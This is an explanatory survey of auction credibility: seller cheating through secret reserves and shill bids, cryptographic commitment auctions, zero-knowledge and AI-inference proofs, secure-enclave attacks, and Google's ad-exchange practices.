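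An ascending auction removes the temptation because the seller can go back to bidder 1 and ask for more. In a first-price auction she can't do that once he has bid, so she gambles on getting more from bidder 2. In an ascending auction, her best move is to follow the rules by asking bidder 2 whether he will beat the current price and, if he will, letting the two compete. Lying about the reserve doesn't help her either, because each bidder does best to stay in up to his value whatever she tells him.

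The Dutch auction, with its falling price, lacks this protection. The first bid ends the sale, so the seller can't use it against later bidders, but she can learn from bidders who decline. Suppose her cost is $700, her reserve is $2,000, and every bidder except the last has declined. If she follows the rules, the last bidder accepts half the time, for an average profit of 0.5 × $1,300 = $650. She can instead pretend to have no cost and let the price fall to $1,000 for him alone. He believes he has many rivals, so if he values the object at $2,000, he accepts early, at $1,800 or more when the auction has enough bidders. Otherwise he accepts at $1,000. Her average profit is then at least 0.5 × $1,800 + 0.5 × $1,000 − $700 = $700.

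A seller who needs sealed bids can remain credible by giving up some revenue. She fixes the permitted bids in advance, whatever her cost, and keeps the object if the best bid is below her cost. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a cost that is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, the optimal auction earns an average profit of about 0.266, and a first-price auction with a fixed minimum bid of 0.625 earns 0.246. Banchio and colleagues raise the latter to 0.263 by also permitting a bid of exactly 0.5, which the seller accepts only when her cost is 0.

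### Shill bids

A seller can also invent competitors. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) quotes Christie's New York conditions of sale, which let the auctioneer "move the bidding backwards or forwards" as he or she decides. According to *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Zeng, 2026), New York City in 2022 repealed the rule that allowed invented bids only below the secret reserve price, though the major auction houses said they would keep following it.

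eBay forbids shill bidding. Even so, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *How Serious is Shill Bidding in Online Auctions?*, estimated that about 9% of bidders on its car site, eBay Motors, were shills and that 22% of listings contained shill bids. Their data cover used Toyotas listed between June 2008 and March 2009. They couldn't see who was behind a bid, so they scored bidders on suspicious habits, such as bidding almost exclusively in one seller's auctions. eBay also hid most of each bidder's name, so they first had to work out which bids came from the same person. When they tried their method on bidders with visible names, it was right about 81% of the time. The estimate is therefore rough, and it may count some keen but unlucky buyers as shills. The listings they classed as shilled opened at lower prices, which attracted bidders, and sold for more. The gain was about 5.5% of the car's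 Blue Book value, a standard estimate of what a used car is worth.

Komo and colleagues ask which auction formats make shill (fake) bids unprofitable, assuming that fake bidders see every earlier move. An auction is weakly shill-proof if the seller can't expect to gain from fake bids when she knows only the likely range of bidders' values and what the bidding has revealed. It is strongly shill-proof if she couldn't gain from them even if she knew every real bidder's value.

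The ascending auction with the optimal reserve is weakly shill-proof, because pushing the price up risks losing the last bidder. It is not strongly shill-proof, because a seller who knows that the last collector will pay $100 for the stamp can bid against him up to $99 without risk. In a Dutch auction this knowledge doesn't help her, because a fake bid ends the sale and leaves her with the stamp unsold. Komo and colleagues prove that, among optimal auctions in which everyone sees every move, only the Dutch auction with the right reserve is strongly shill-proof. The theorem doesn't cover sealed first-price auctions, where bidders don't see each other's moves, but a fake bid can't change what the winner pays there either.

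The second-price auction fails even the weak test unless the seller has set the right reserve and sees no bids, for example because a trusted third party runs the sale. An operator who wants truthful bids but finds an ascending auction too slow can stop the rising price partway and take sealed second-price bids from the remaining bidders. This is weakly shill-proof for some distributions of bidders' values, because a fake bidder who stays in that long may win.

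A reserve price sometimes leaves the object unsold. Fish sellers may prefer to sell every time, to whoever values the fish most, because fish spoils. The Honolulu-Sydney fish auctions start at a middle price, which rises if someone bids and falls if nobody does. Komo and colleagues show that for shill bidding to be unprofitable under every distribution of values, a public auction that always sells to the highest-value bidder must end with a falling price when all values are below the usual reserve.

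This advice conflicts with the advice for secret costs, where the ascending auction was safe and the Dutch auction was not. To trick Dutch bidders, the seller must privately lower the price for one of them, which she can't do if everyone knows the reserve and watches the same clock. To trick ascending bidders, she must know how much they would pay. An operator with a long record of past bids should therefore announce its reserve publicly and run a Dutch auction. If it knows little about its bidders but can't make public announcements, an ascending auction is the better choice. If both problems occur, a sealed first-price auction with a fixed minimum bid is a reasonable fallback, though it gives up some revenue.

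### Fake bidders who never need to bid

Komo and colleagues fix the number of potential bidders, so a fake bidder can do harm only by bidding. Zeng lets the number vary, which gives the seller another way to cheat. In the first-price stamp auction, the highest of the three bids was $67. If the seller registers a fake fourth collector, the three real collectors see an extra rival and bid three quarters of their values instead of two thirds. The winner then pays $75, even if the fake collector bids almost nothing.

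Zeng calls an auction "lit" if it reveals the number of bidders and "dark" if it conceals it. In Zeng's model, any number of buyers may turn up, and the seller may learn their values before choosing her fake bids. No optimal lit auction can both deter the seller from shill bidding and guarantee that no buyer ends up worse off than if he had stayed away. The dark first-price auction does both. It is essentially the only optimal dark format that does so and also gives buyers no reason to use fake identities. Zeng notes that Google's first-price advertising auction is dark in practice, because advertisers typically don't learn how many rivals they have.

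The same precaution applies to the Dutch auction, where bidders also accept earlier if they see more rivals. If the operator has to show the number of bidders, its best option against a well-informed seller is a posted price fixed before any bidders arrive, because the seller could invent rivals to charge any extra that real rivals would let her charge.

Buyers and suppliers can use fake bidders too. Zeng describes a procurement auction in which the suppliers with the lowest sealed offers go through to a live final. The cheapest supplier can repeat its offer under other names until it fills every place in the final. The fake suppliers then withdraw, and the real one wins at its opening offer.

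### Hiding losing bids from the operator

Bidders may also worry about what the operator will do with their bids after the sale, such as using them to set the next reserve. To run a second-price auction of the stamp, the operator has to know that the second-highest bid was 60, but it doesn't need to know that the lowest was 20. Haupt and Hitzig (2021), in *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, built a criterion on this idea. Under contextual privacy, the operator may learn that a participant has one value rather than another only if the difference would change the outcome, given everyone else's values. Write F(θ) for the outcome when the values are θ, and z(θ) for the operator's full record of questions and answers. The criterion requires, for every participant i and every alternative value θᵢ′, that

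if F(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ) = F(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), then z(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ) = z(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ).

A Dutch auction is contextually private, meaning the operator learns only what it needs to determine the outcome, because the losers reveal only that they had not accepted before the winner did. A second-price auction can't be contextually private if the operator questions bidders one at a time. Haupt and Hitzig show that it can be if the operator can ask how many bidders would pay at least a given price without learning which ones.

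*Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) proves that even a weaker form of privacy, which requires only that the operator can't distinguish between losing values that are both below the price, makes a second-price auction open to cheating. In the paper's example, values are whole numbers from 0 to 100, three bidders have values of 100, 10 and 1, and ties go to the lowest-numbered bidder. The operator privately asks bidders whether their value is at least some threshold.

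If the threshold falls from 100, bidder 1 says yes at once. The operator keeps asking the others until bidder 2 says yes at 10, and stops there. It never learns whether bidder 3's value is 1 or 9. But it knew bidder 1 would pay 100 before it found the price of 10, so it can charge him 100 and let him assume a rival had the same value.

If the threshold rises from 1, bidder 3 says yes at 1 and no at 2. This tells the operator that bidder 3's value is exactly 1, although a value of 2 would have led to the same winner and price. But the operator doesn't learn how far above 10 bidder 1 would have gone.

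Nakamura and Okamoto's theorem covers every way of asking private questions, provided the operator doesn't choose them at random. With at least three bidders and three possible values, no such second-price auction can both hide losing values below the price and be credible, even in the version of the credibility test that needs no probabilities. On the scale from 0 to 100, the argument runs as follows:

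1. Take the first question whose answer tells the operator anything, and call the bidder who receives it Adam. The operator knows nothing yet about the others, so two of them might have the top value of 100.
2. In that case the price is 100, and Adam loses with any value below it. Privacy forbids the operator to tell these lower values apart, so Adam has to give the same answer for all of them.
3. The question must therefore amount to "Is your value 100?"
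4. If Adam says yes, the operator can work out his truthful answers to all later questions. It puts his questions on hold, questions the others, and finds out who should win and at what price.
5. If Adam should lose, the operator sends him the questions it held back and follows the rules. If he should win, it sends him the questions he would have received against a rival with a value of 100, and charges him 100. (If Adam would lose every tie, it uses 99.) The other bidders see only what honest conduct would have shown them.

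This deviation never reduces revenue and sometimes raises it, so the auction isn't credible.

The proof guarantees a profitable lie only when someone has the top value, which may be rare. With a falling threshold, however, the operator learns the winner's value in every sale. With three bidders and uniform values, it can raise the average price from about 50 to about 75. On a whole-number scale, a credible second-price auction can guarantee this privacy to at most two bidders, however many take part. Nakamura and Okamoto prove that a version with a rising threshold is credible under their test, but it requires a particular order of questions and an operator that must sell.

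### What a shared public record would change

Nakamura and Okamoto's conflict depends on strictly private communication. It disappears if the operator must end the sale with one announcement, identical for all bidders, that names the price and the losing bidder who set it. In the example, the honest announcement is "bidder 2, at 10". If the operator announced "bidder 2, at 100", bidder 2 would know he never agreed to 100. Only bidder 1 agreed to that price, and the announcement can't name him because he won. But everyone learns bidder 2's value. Gao and Tang's *Private From Whom?* (2025) proves more generally that designers must trade off hiding information from the operator against hiding it from other bidders.

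Banchio and colleagues' result against first-price auctions also no longer holds if the seller announces her reserve publicly before contacting anyone. The same is true if she sets a public deadline, such as noon on Sunday, accepts bids only then, and has quoted every reserve by that time, because she has no early bid to exploit. The second-price auction becomes credible if the operator publishes all bids and bidders' identities afterwards, as the American and Canadian spectrum regulators do.

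A seller who announces a public reserve can still make a side deal with a bidder. In the dollar example, a seller with no cost could approach bidder 1 before the announcement and promise that if he bids $1,480, she will announce a reserve of $2,000 and secretly sell to him at $1,480 if bidder 2 declines. A bidder 1 with the higher value gains $260 on average instead of $250, and the seller earns $1,740 instead of $1,667. Banchio and colleagues show that the ascending auction withstands such offers.

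A public record doesn't solve the problem of fake bidders, because the results on them don't depend on private messages. If the bidder who sets the price works for the operator, he won't object to a false price next to his name, so someone has to check that the bidders on the record are real and independent. The operator should also publish the record only after bidding closes, because showing the number of bidders earlier lets a seller inflate it. Haupt and Hitzig's result also still applies with a public record, because it is about what the operator learns, not what it tells bidders.

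The table assumes an operator that wants revenue and bidders with private values.

| Situation | Format | Condition or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders know the seller's cost and the reserve, and all bidders are real | First-price or ascending | First-price bidders must guess what rivals will bid |
| Secret cost, private messages | Ascending | Takes several rounds |
| Secret cost, private messages, one round only | First-price with fixed permitted bids and a right to refuse | Some loss of revenue |
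| Secret cost, publicly announced reserve | First-price | Side deals remain possible |
| Shill bids by a seller who knows little about bidders' values | Ascending with the optimal reserve | Becomes unsafe if the seller learns the values |
| Shill bids by a seller who knows bidders' values | Dutch with a public reserve, or sealed first-price | Conceal the number of bidders |
| Shill bids by a seller who knows bidders' values, and the number of bidders must be visible | Posted price | Gives up the gain from competition |
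| Losers want to hide their values from the operator | Dutch with a public reserve | Bidders must guess what rivals will bid |
| Losers want to hide their values, and bidders want to bid truthfully | Second-price with a falling threshold and a public record of the price-setter | Everyone learns the price-setter's value, and all bidders must be real |
| The operator can return with a higher price after seeing the bids | Posted price | Sornwanee proves this only for a single buyer |

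## Binding the operator with cryptography and secure hardware

The second-price auction isn't credible because the operator can read the winner's bid and then invent a rival's. It couldn't do this if it had to commit to every bid, including its own fake ones, before reading any. Cryptography can enforce this without a trusted third party. The resulting auction is optimal, strategy-proof and credible, and it avoids the trilemma by using two rounds instead of one.

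### A digital sealed envelope

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. A bidder combines his bid with a random number, called a pad, and sends only the result. Later he opens the commitment by sending the bid and the pad, and anyone can check them by redoing the calculation. The commitment must hide the bid until he opens it, and bind him so that he can't open it as a different bid.

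Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, describe a standard scheme. It uses a large prime and two fixed numbers, g and h. To commit to a bid m with a pad r, the bidder calculates

gᵐ × hʳ

and sends the remainder after division by the prime. Take toy values: a prime of 23, g = 2 and h = 3. A bid of 6 with a pad of 4 gives 2⁶ × 3⁴ = 5,184, which leaves a remainder of 9. Someone who sees the 9 learns nothing about the bid, because a bid of 7 with a pad of 8 also gives 9, and so does every other bid from 0 to 10 with the right pad.

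The bidder could cheat with such small numbers by opening the 9 as a bid of 7. If the prime were hundreds of digits long, he would first have to work out which power of g equals h, which the scheme assumes no one has the computing power to do.

An auction also needs a safeguard against an operator that turns a bidder's commitment into a commitment to a slightly lower bid. In arithmetic with remainders after division by 23, multiplying by 12 undoes a multiplication by 2. An operator that receives the 9 can therefore calculate 9 × 12 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 16, a commitment to a bid of 5 with the same pad of 4. The operator has now committed to a bid one below the real one without knowing either bid. Once the bidder opens his commitment, the operator can open its own and charge him almost his full bid. Ferreira and Weinberg prevent this by adding digital signatures.

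### Commit, forward, reveal, forward

With bidders who all draw their values from the same distribution, their deferred revelation auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price, run in four steps:

1. Each bidder sends the operator a commitment to his bid and a deposit.
2. The operator forwards all the commitments to all the bidders.
3. Each bidder opens his commitment by sending the operator his bid and pad.
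4. The operator forwards the bids and pads to all the bidders, who check them.

The operator then applies the second-price rule and the reserve to the opened bids. Anyone who hasn't opened his commitment loses his deposit to the winner.

To charge 99 dollars in the stamp auction, the operator now needs a commitment that opens to 99 and that it sent before it knew about the bid of 100.

Without the deposit, the auction fails. It needs a rule for bidders who never open their commitments. If the auction waited for them, anyone could block it by bidding and disappearing. If it started again, the operator would already know some of the bids. The plain version therefore counts an unopened bid as zero, and the operator can exploit this by committing to fake bids of 70, 80, 90, 110 and 120. When the collector opens his bid of 100, the operator opens the first three fakes and charges him 90, leaving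 the other two sealed, which look to him like bids from people who lost their connection.

With deposits, the operator loses two of them if it uses the same trick. The lost deposits must go to the winner, because the operator would lose nothing if it paid them to itself. The winner can work out how much he should receive by counting the unopened commitments.

The case for truthful bidding is slightly weaker here than in an ordinary second-price auction. Truthful bidding is best as long as the other bidders open their bids, but an untruthful bid could be better if someone followed a strange strategy, such as refusing to open after seeing one particular commitment.

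### How large the deposit must be

Suppose there is one real bidder, whose value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the reserve is 0.5. An honest operator sells half the time and earns 0.25 on average. Now suppose the operator commits to one fake bid x above 0.5, with a deposit of d.

- If the real value is above x, which has probability 1 − x, the operator opens the fake. The price rises from 0.5 to x, a gain of x − 0.5.
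- If the value is between 0.5 and x, which has probability x − 0.5, the fake is too high. The operator can open it and lose a sale worth 0.5, or leave it sealed, sell at 0.5 and forfeit d. It chooses whichever costs less.
- If the value is below 0.5, there is no sale with or without the fake.

The average change in revenue is

(1 − x)(x − 0.5) − (x − 0.5) × min(d, 0.5) = (x − 0.5) × [1 − x − min(d, 0.5)].

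A fake bid of x is profitable only if the deposit is below 1 − x. Since x is above 0.5, 1 − x is below 0.5, so a deposit of 0.5 makes any single fake bid lose money. Without a deposit, the most profitable fake bid is 0.75, which raises average revenue by a quarter, to 0.3125. With a deposit of 0.2, the most profitable fake bid is 0.65, which adds only 0.0225 to average revenue.

Without a deposit, more fake bids earn the operator more money, because it can open whichever fake is just below the real bid. Nine fakes at 0.55, 0.60 and so on up to 0.95 earn 0.3625 on average. With more closely spaced fakes, the average approaches 0.375, which is what the operator would earn by charging the bidder his full value whenever that value is at least the reserve.

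With a deposit of 0.5 per commitment, leaving two fakes sealed costs 1, the most the bidder could pay, so only the top fake is worth concealing. If the operator adds a second fake at the best place, halfway between 0.5 and x, its average revenue is 0.25 − 0.75(x − 0.5)², compared with 0.25 − (x − 0.5)² for the single fake. The second fake reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it, and adding a third doesn't change revenue.

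### Which values the proof covers

Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a deposit equal to the reserve is enough for any number of bidders if the distribution of values has a monotone hazard rate. Roughly, this means that as the price rises, the remaining buyers become no less likely to drop out at the next small increase. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions qualify.

Their proof uses a quantity from auction theory called the virtual value. If F(v) is the probability that a value is at most v, and f(v) is its density, the virtual value is

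φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

In a strategy-proof auction, average revenue equals the average virtual value of the winner. In the example φ(v) = 2v − 1, which is zero at the reserve of 0.5, and averaging it over the sales gives 0.25, as it should. The proof then divides the operator's possible sales into two cases:

- The winner's bid is above every fake that the operator sent him. The operator chose those fakes without knowing his bid, so they only act as a reserve, and no reserve beats the optimal one.
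- At least one fake is above his bid. The operator must forfeit a deposit to sell to him, so it keeps at most his value minus the reserve. With a monotone hazard rate, φ(v) starts at zero at the reserve and rises at least as fast as v, so this is no more than the virtual value.

In both cases the operator earns no more than it would by following the rules.

The argument fails when a few buyers might have enormous values. Ferreira and Weinberg consider a single buyer whose chance of having a value of at least v is 1/v, for v from 1 upwards. An honest operator earns 1 on average. For any deposit L, a dishonest operator can commit to ten fake bids, the first at 100L and each later one 100 times the one before. It forfeits deposits only if the buyer's value exceeds 100L, and then at most ten of them, so it loses no more than 0.1 on average. Each fake bid brings in about 0.99 on average, so the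 operator earns at least 9.8 on average after forfeits.

Some distributions fall between these extremes, such as one where the chance that a value exceeds v is 1/v². With several bidders, no deposit makes cheating entirely unprofitable under this distribution. A large enough deposit can limit the gain to a chosen percentage, but the amount in Ferreira and Weinberg's proof is hardly practical. With ten bidders and a limit of 1%, their formula gives a deposit of 160,000 times the reserve.

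### Public messages, more rounds and several items

*Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2023) traces the problem with these intermediate distributions to the operator's control over the messages. Suppose there are two real bidders, Ann and Bob. The operator forwards Bob's commitment to Ann but hides Ann's from Bob. It asks Ann to open first, learns her bid, and then sends Bob a fake commitment to a slightly higher bid. Neither sees anything wrong, because Ann thinks she is facing Bob and Bob thinks he is facing someone else.

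If bidders publish their commitments on a channel that everyone reads, the operator can still add fake bids but can no longer delete, delay or alter real ones. Chitra and colleagues suggest using a public blockchain as this channel. They prove that the two-round auction is then fully credible for the intermediate distributions too, including the 1/v² case, although the result does not extend to some distributions with still heavier tails.

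Another solution, which Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg (2022) present in *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions*, keeps messages private and uses more rounds. Bidders first commit to their bids. In each round, the operator asks them whether they would go above a rising threshold, and those who say yes must increase their deposit. When at most one bidder is left, all bidders open their commitments, including those who quit earlier, and anyone who lied about a threshold forfeits their deposit to the winner. A fake bidder who stays in for many rounds therefore risks losing a large deposit.

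This works for every distribution with a finite best price for a single buyer, even the 1/v case. Thresholds rise by a percentage each round, so the auction is much faster than an ordinary ascending one. Going from $1 to $1,024 takes 1,023 rounds in one-dollar steps but only ten if the threshold doubles each time. The average number of rounds stays below a fixed limit, but an unlucky sale can take longer.

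Selling several items gives the operator new ways to cheat. An operator with three identical items can announce four, as long as one of its fake bidders wins the extra one. In *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, Ganesh and Zhang (2025) prove that the deposits for a single item are still enough if all messages are public and the limits on who can win together form a matroid. In a matroid, any part of a feasible group of winners is also feasible, and a smaller feasible group can always add a new member from a larger one and stay feasible. A limit of one identical item per bidder qualifies, as do separate quotas for different regions. They also show that the two-round auction isn't credible for other kinds of limits. If messages are private, selling several items requires larger deposits.

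*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* covers a more general case, in which bidders share divisible capacity such as network bandwidth. A public ascending auction is credible and strategy-proof in this case, but it maximises the total benefit to everyone instead of the operator's revenue. Bidders have to broadcast their own messages, the operator has to prove its capacity figures, and someone has to check that every bidder is real.

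### Proving that a hidden rule was followed

So far everyone knows the rule and only the bids are secret. Sometimes the operator also wants to hide part of the rule, such as a reserve price that would reveal its costs, but then bidders can't tell whether it chose the reserve after reading their bids.

Goethe wanted to find out what a publisher would pay for a poem, so he gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and asked the publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) retells the story and shows how to replace the lawyer with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

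In their simplest example, a seller chooses a price from 0 to 7, say 5, and writes it in binary as 101. For each digit, she sends a random power of g if the digit is 0 and a random power of h if it is 1. The buyer can't tell which is which. But the seller knows only one exponent for each number she sent, so she can't later pass off a 1 as a 0. The buyer then states the most he would pay. If it is at least 5, they trade at 5. If it is less, the seller proves that the price she committed to is higher, and the buyer never learns how much higher. In the proofs, she shows that she knows certain exponents without disclosing them.

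Canetti and colleagues write that their examples need little enough computation to run on smartwatches. Their general theorem covers any rule and any number of participants. The operator can also prove properties of the hidden rule, for instance that it is strategy-proof. This does much to solve the problem of the secret reserve, but it doesn't stop shill bids. An operator that enters a fake bid of 99 under another name can still correctly prove that its rule gives a price of 99.

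### Proving which model produced an answer

If an AI model ranks the offers or proposes a settlement, the rule consists of billions of numbers, called weights. A participant who receives the model's answer can't tell whether the operator used the promised model, a cheaper one, or one that it had secretly retrained. In a proof of inference, the operator publishes a commitment to the weights W and later proves that

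y = F(W, x, r),

where y is the answer, x is the input, and r is a random seed that the operator didn't choose.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers takes about a billion multiplications. A verifier can check a claimed result by applying both the original tables and the result to the same random list of 1,000 numbers and comparing the outputs, which takes about three million multiplications. A wrong result will almost certainly fail this check. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea, and their verifiers don't need the weights.

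| Proof system | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, on 32 processor threads | GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds for 16 tokens |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | 150 seconds per token |
| Sable, on one graphics chip | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, on one graphics chip | Llama 4 Maverick | 1 second for about 111 tokens |

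A token is a word or part of a word. Llama 4 Maverick has about 401 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. The first three figures come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), and the last two from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The table gives only a rough comparison because the hardware differs, but the progress is large.

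Solberg's system, Sable, produces a proof covering a whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. Generating the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the reply and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check.

Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can change with the hardware, so Sable proves the computations of a version that uses only whole numbers. This version's first choice of token matches the original's in 86.3% of positions. The operator must use the whole-number version in its market, because a proof about one version doesn't guarantee anything about the other. Sable's proofs also leak a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to expose a secret model. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are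 already public.

FlashProve, from the AI company Anthropic, keeps the weights secret, and its proofs are much smaller, at about 19 megabytes. According to Solberg, however, it checks only one token by default, and it doesn't check random choices. An operator could also cut off the end of a reply, such as a condition protecting one side in an AI mediator's proposal, and the proof would still be valid for the shorter reply. A follow-up design, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), needs at least 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or about 13 terabytes for a model the size of Maverick.

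*Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered such proofs, and judged them orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use with the largest models. Sable and FlashProve, both from November, suggest this was too pessimistic for important decisions, though not for auctions that last milliseconds. An operator that makes many small decisions could publish commitments to all its inputs and answers, then prove a random sample that someone else picks. At Sable's prices, a thousand proofs of 4,096 tokens would cost about 64 dollars.

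*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that needs even less computation. The operator commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along one path through the network. This checks only a sample of the calculation, and it discloses the weights on that path.

### Running the rule in a secure enclave

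A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program the processor's owner can't read or alter. When the program starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. Participants compare this fingerprint with that of the published program, a check called attestation. An enclave avoids the heavy computation of a proof of inference and can also keep bids secret from the operator, which the proof alone doesn't do.

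In return, participants have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, points out that the hardware's owner usually also runs the software that manages it. The technology is meant to protect against the owner's software, but it still relies on the owner not to tamper with the machine. That assumption is awkward when the operator owns the server, because the enclave is supposed to restrain the operator.

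The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack called TEE.fail in October, weeks after two others, Battering RAM and WireTap. Researchers attached a device to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems. An operator with such keys can forge an attestation, so that participants see the right fingerprint whatever program is running. The researchers also used the keys to get around the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. SecurityWeek notes that the attack requires physical access to the machine, which a market operator with its own servers has. The device costs less than 1,000 dollars, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Unveil TEE.Fail, a Low-Cost DDR5 Bus Attack*, and the researchers demonstrated forged attestations on BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain.

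Anyone who relies on an enclave for an auction or an AI mediator should therefore ask who can open the server's case. An independent data centre is a better host than the operator.

### False inputs and unfair rules

Proofs and enclaves can show that the stated rule ran on the stated inputs, but neither can show that the inputs were genuine or that the rule was fair.

The problem with inputs is especially clear with AI agents that look things up. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs cover a single run of the model but not the tools it calls. A provider could invent the result of a price search, feed it to the promised model, and prove that the model processed that input correctly.

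The simplest false input to a market is a fake bidder. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* compares two ways an operator can cheat in simulated markets for shared capacity. Slightly raising a rival's bid earned the operator less than 0.02% of the market's total value, while inventing a bidder earned between 0.9% and 2.2%. When the researchers removed the check on bidders' identities, their verification program accepted the invented bidder.

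Ferreira and Weinberg's deposits make fake bidders expensive, which works even when nobody knows who the bidders are. But their calculation assumes the operator wants only revenue. An operator whose affiliate would profit from winning the auction might be willing to lose a deposit that would otherwise deter it.

A rule can also be unfair even when the operator follows it. Suppose an auctioneer knows from past sales that one collector will pay 100 dollars for the stamp. The auctioneer can commit to a secret reserve of 99 dollars before the sale and later prove that the reserve never changed. Likewise, a platform can train a model to rank its own products first, commit to the weights, and prove that this model produced every ranking.

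### Blockchain fees and Danish sugar beets

Blockchains auction the limited space in each block to users who want to record transactions. Bitcoin uses a first-price auction. Essaidi and colleagues note that Ethereum did too until 5 August 2021, when it switched to a posted price that adapts over time. They also cite a proof by Chung and Shi that a strategy-proof rule for such fees can resist collusion between bidders and the miner, who assembles the block, only if the miner receives none of the money. The system has to destroy the payments, so the miner gains no revenue by inflating them.

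Denmark used cryptography to hide bids from the operator by dividing the operator's work among several organisations. Suppose that at a certain price one farmer wants to buy 60 tonnes and another wants 40. The first splits his 60 into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 250, −310 and 120, and sends one to each of three organisations. The second does the same with his 40. Each organisation adds up the numbers it receives and announces the total. The three totals add up to 100, the demand at that price, although no organisation has seen either bid.

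The market was an auction of allowances for growing sugar beets, described in a 2009 account by Bogetoft and others that Canetti and colleagues cite. About 1,200 farmers took part in January 2008, trading some 25,000 tonnes of production rights. The joint calculation took about half an hour. The sugar company Danisco, the growers' association and a research project each ran one of the three computers. Danisco bought the beets, so farmers had good reason to hide from it what growing them was worth to them.

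The Danish farmers' bids stayed secret only as long as three organisations didn't pool their numbers. The farmers could rely on these organisations because they knew them and two of the three had opposing interests. Ferreira and Weinberg reject methods that depend on an honest majority of participants for anonymous online auctions, because an operator there can invent thousands of participants.

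## How advertising auctions departed from what bidders were told

The Danish farmers could rely on organisations with opposing interests, but in online advertising a single company often receives the messages of both sides. Google runs the tools many advertisers use to bid, the exchange where the bids compete, and the software websites use to choose among the offers. Lawsuits have made many of its internal documents public, so outsiders can compare what Google announced with what it did.

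### From the advertiser to the website

When someone opens a web page with space for an ad, the advertiser's buying tool sends a bid to an ad exchange. The exchange picks a winner and passes an offer to the publisher ad server, which chooses the ad for the website. Google owns a product at each step:

advertiser → Google Ads or DV360 → AdX → DFP → website

Google Ads and DV360 are buying tools, AdX is the exchange, and DFP is the ad server. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the EU Antitrust Decision on Google Adtech* gives the buying tools' market share as 40% to 80% and AdX's as 50%. *Dynamic Sell-side Revshare on AdX*, an internal design document (Pal and Lin, 2014), put Google's fees at 14% for Google Ads and 20% for AdX, so a website received about $6.88 of every $10 an advertiser paid.

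The buying tool is supposed to get ads cheaply for the advertiser, and the ad server is supposed to get the website a high price. The exchange should be neutral about who wins, but Google collected the exchange fee only if the sale went through AdX, its own exchange.

In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in eastern Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had illegally tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. She rejected a claim about a third market, for the networks through which advertisers buy. In September, the European Commission (2025) found that Google had committed two abuses, favouring AdX when DFP selected ads and when Google's buying tools placed bids. According to SCL's *European Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising*, the Commission dated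 this conduct from at least 2014 to 2025.

### First look and header bidding

When ad servers still tried exchanges one at a time, they ranked each exchange by the average price it had paid in the past. But a feature of Google's ad server, called dynamic allocation or "first look", let AdX make a live bid for each visitor before any other exchange. AdX only had to beat the average price on file.

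Suppose a rival exchange has paid an average of $2 per thousand views, the standard unit for display advertising prices. One of its advertisers would pay at a rate of $6 to show an ad to a visitor who is about to buy a car. AdX offers $2.10 and wins, and the rival never learns that the ad space was available.

Google did not hide first look. The website gained ten cents compared with the price on file, but it also lost $3.90 that appears in no record because nobody asked the rival for a bid. A website could have discovered the loss by offering a sample of its visitors to the rival first.

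Websites responded with header bidding, in which code in a web page's header collects live offers from several exchanges and passes the highest to the ad server as the price AdX has to beat. In the example, that price rises from $2 to $6.

### Last look

AdX still had an advantage under header bidding, because it received the best outside offer before it set its own. Google's *AdX/AdMob first price bidder*, an internal account of the move to first-price auctions, gives an example of this "last look". Google Ads bids $4 on AdX, the next bid there is $1, and the best offer from header bidding is $2. AdX wins with the Google Ads bid and pays $2. The rival exchange has to choose its offer without seeing anyone else's.

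Google had a reason for giving AdX last look. AdX ran a second-price auction, so without last look it could offer the website only the runner-up's $1, and an advertiser willing to pay $4 would lose to an outside offer of $2. In court, Google's lawyers also argued that last look raised websites' revenue by giving AdX a chance to beat the best outside bid. The government's expert was R. Ravi, a co-author of the header bidding study by Despotakis and colleagues. According to AdExchanger's *DOJ vs Google your day three download*, he conceded that websites earned more whenever AdX paid more than the outside bid. But he said they gained nothing if AdX merely matched it, which was likely when Google knew the price it had to beat.

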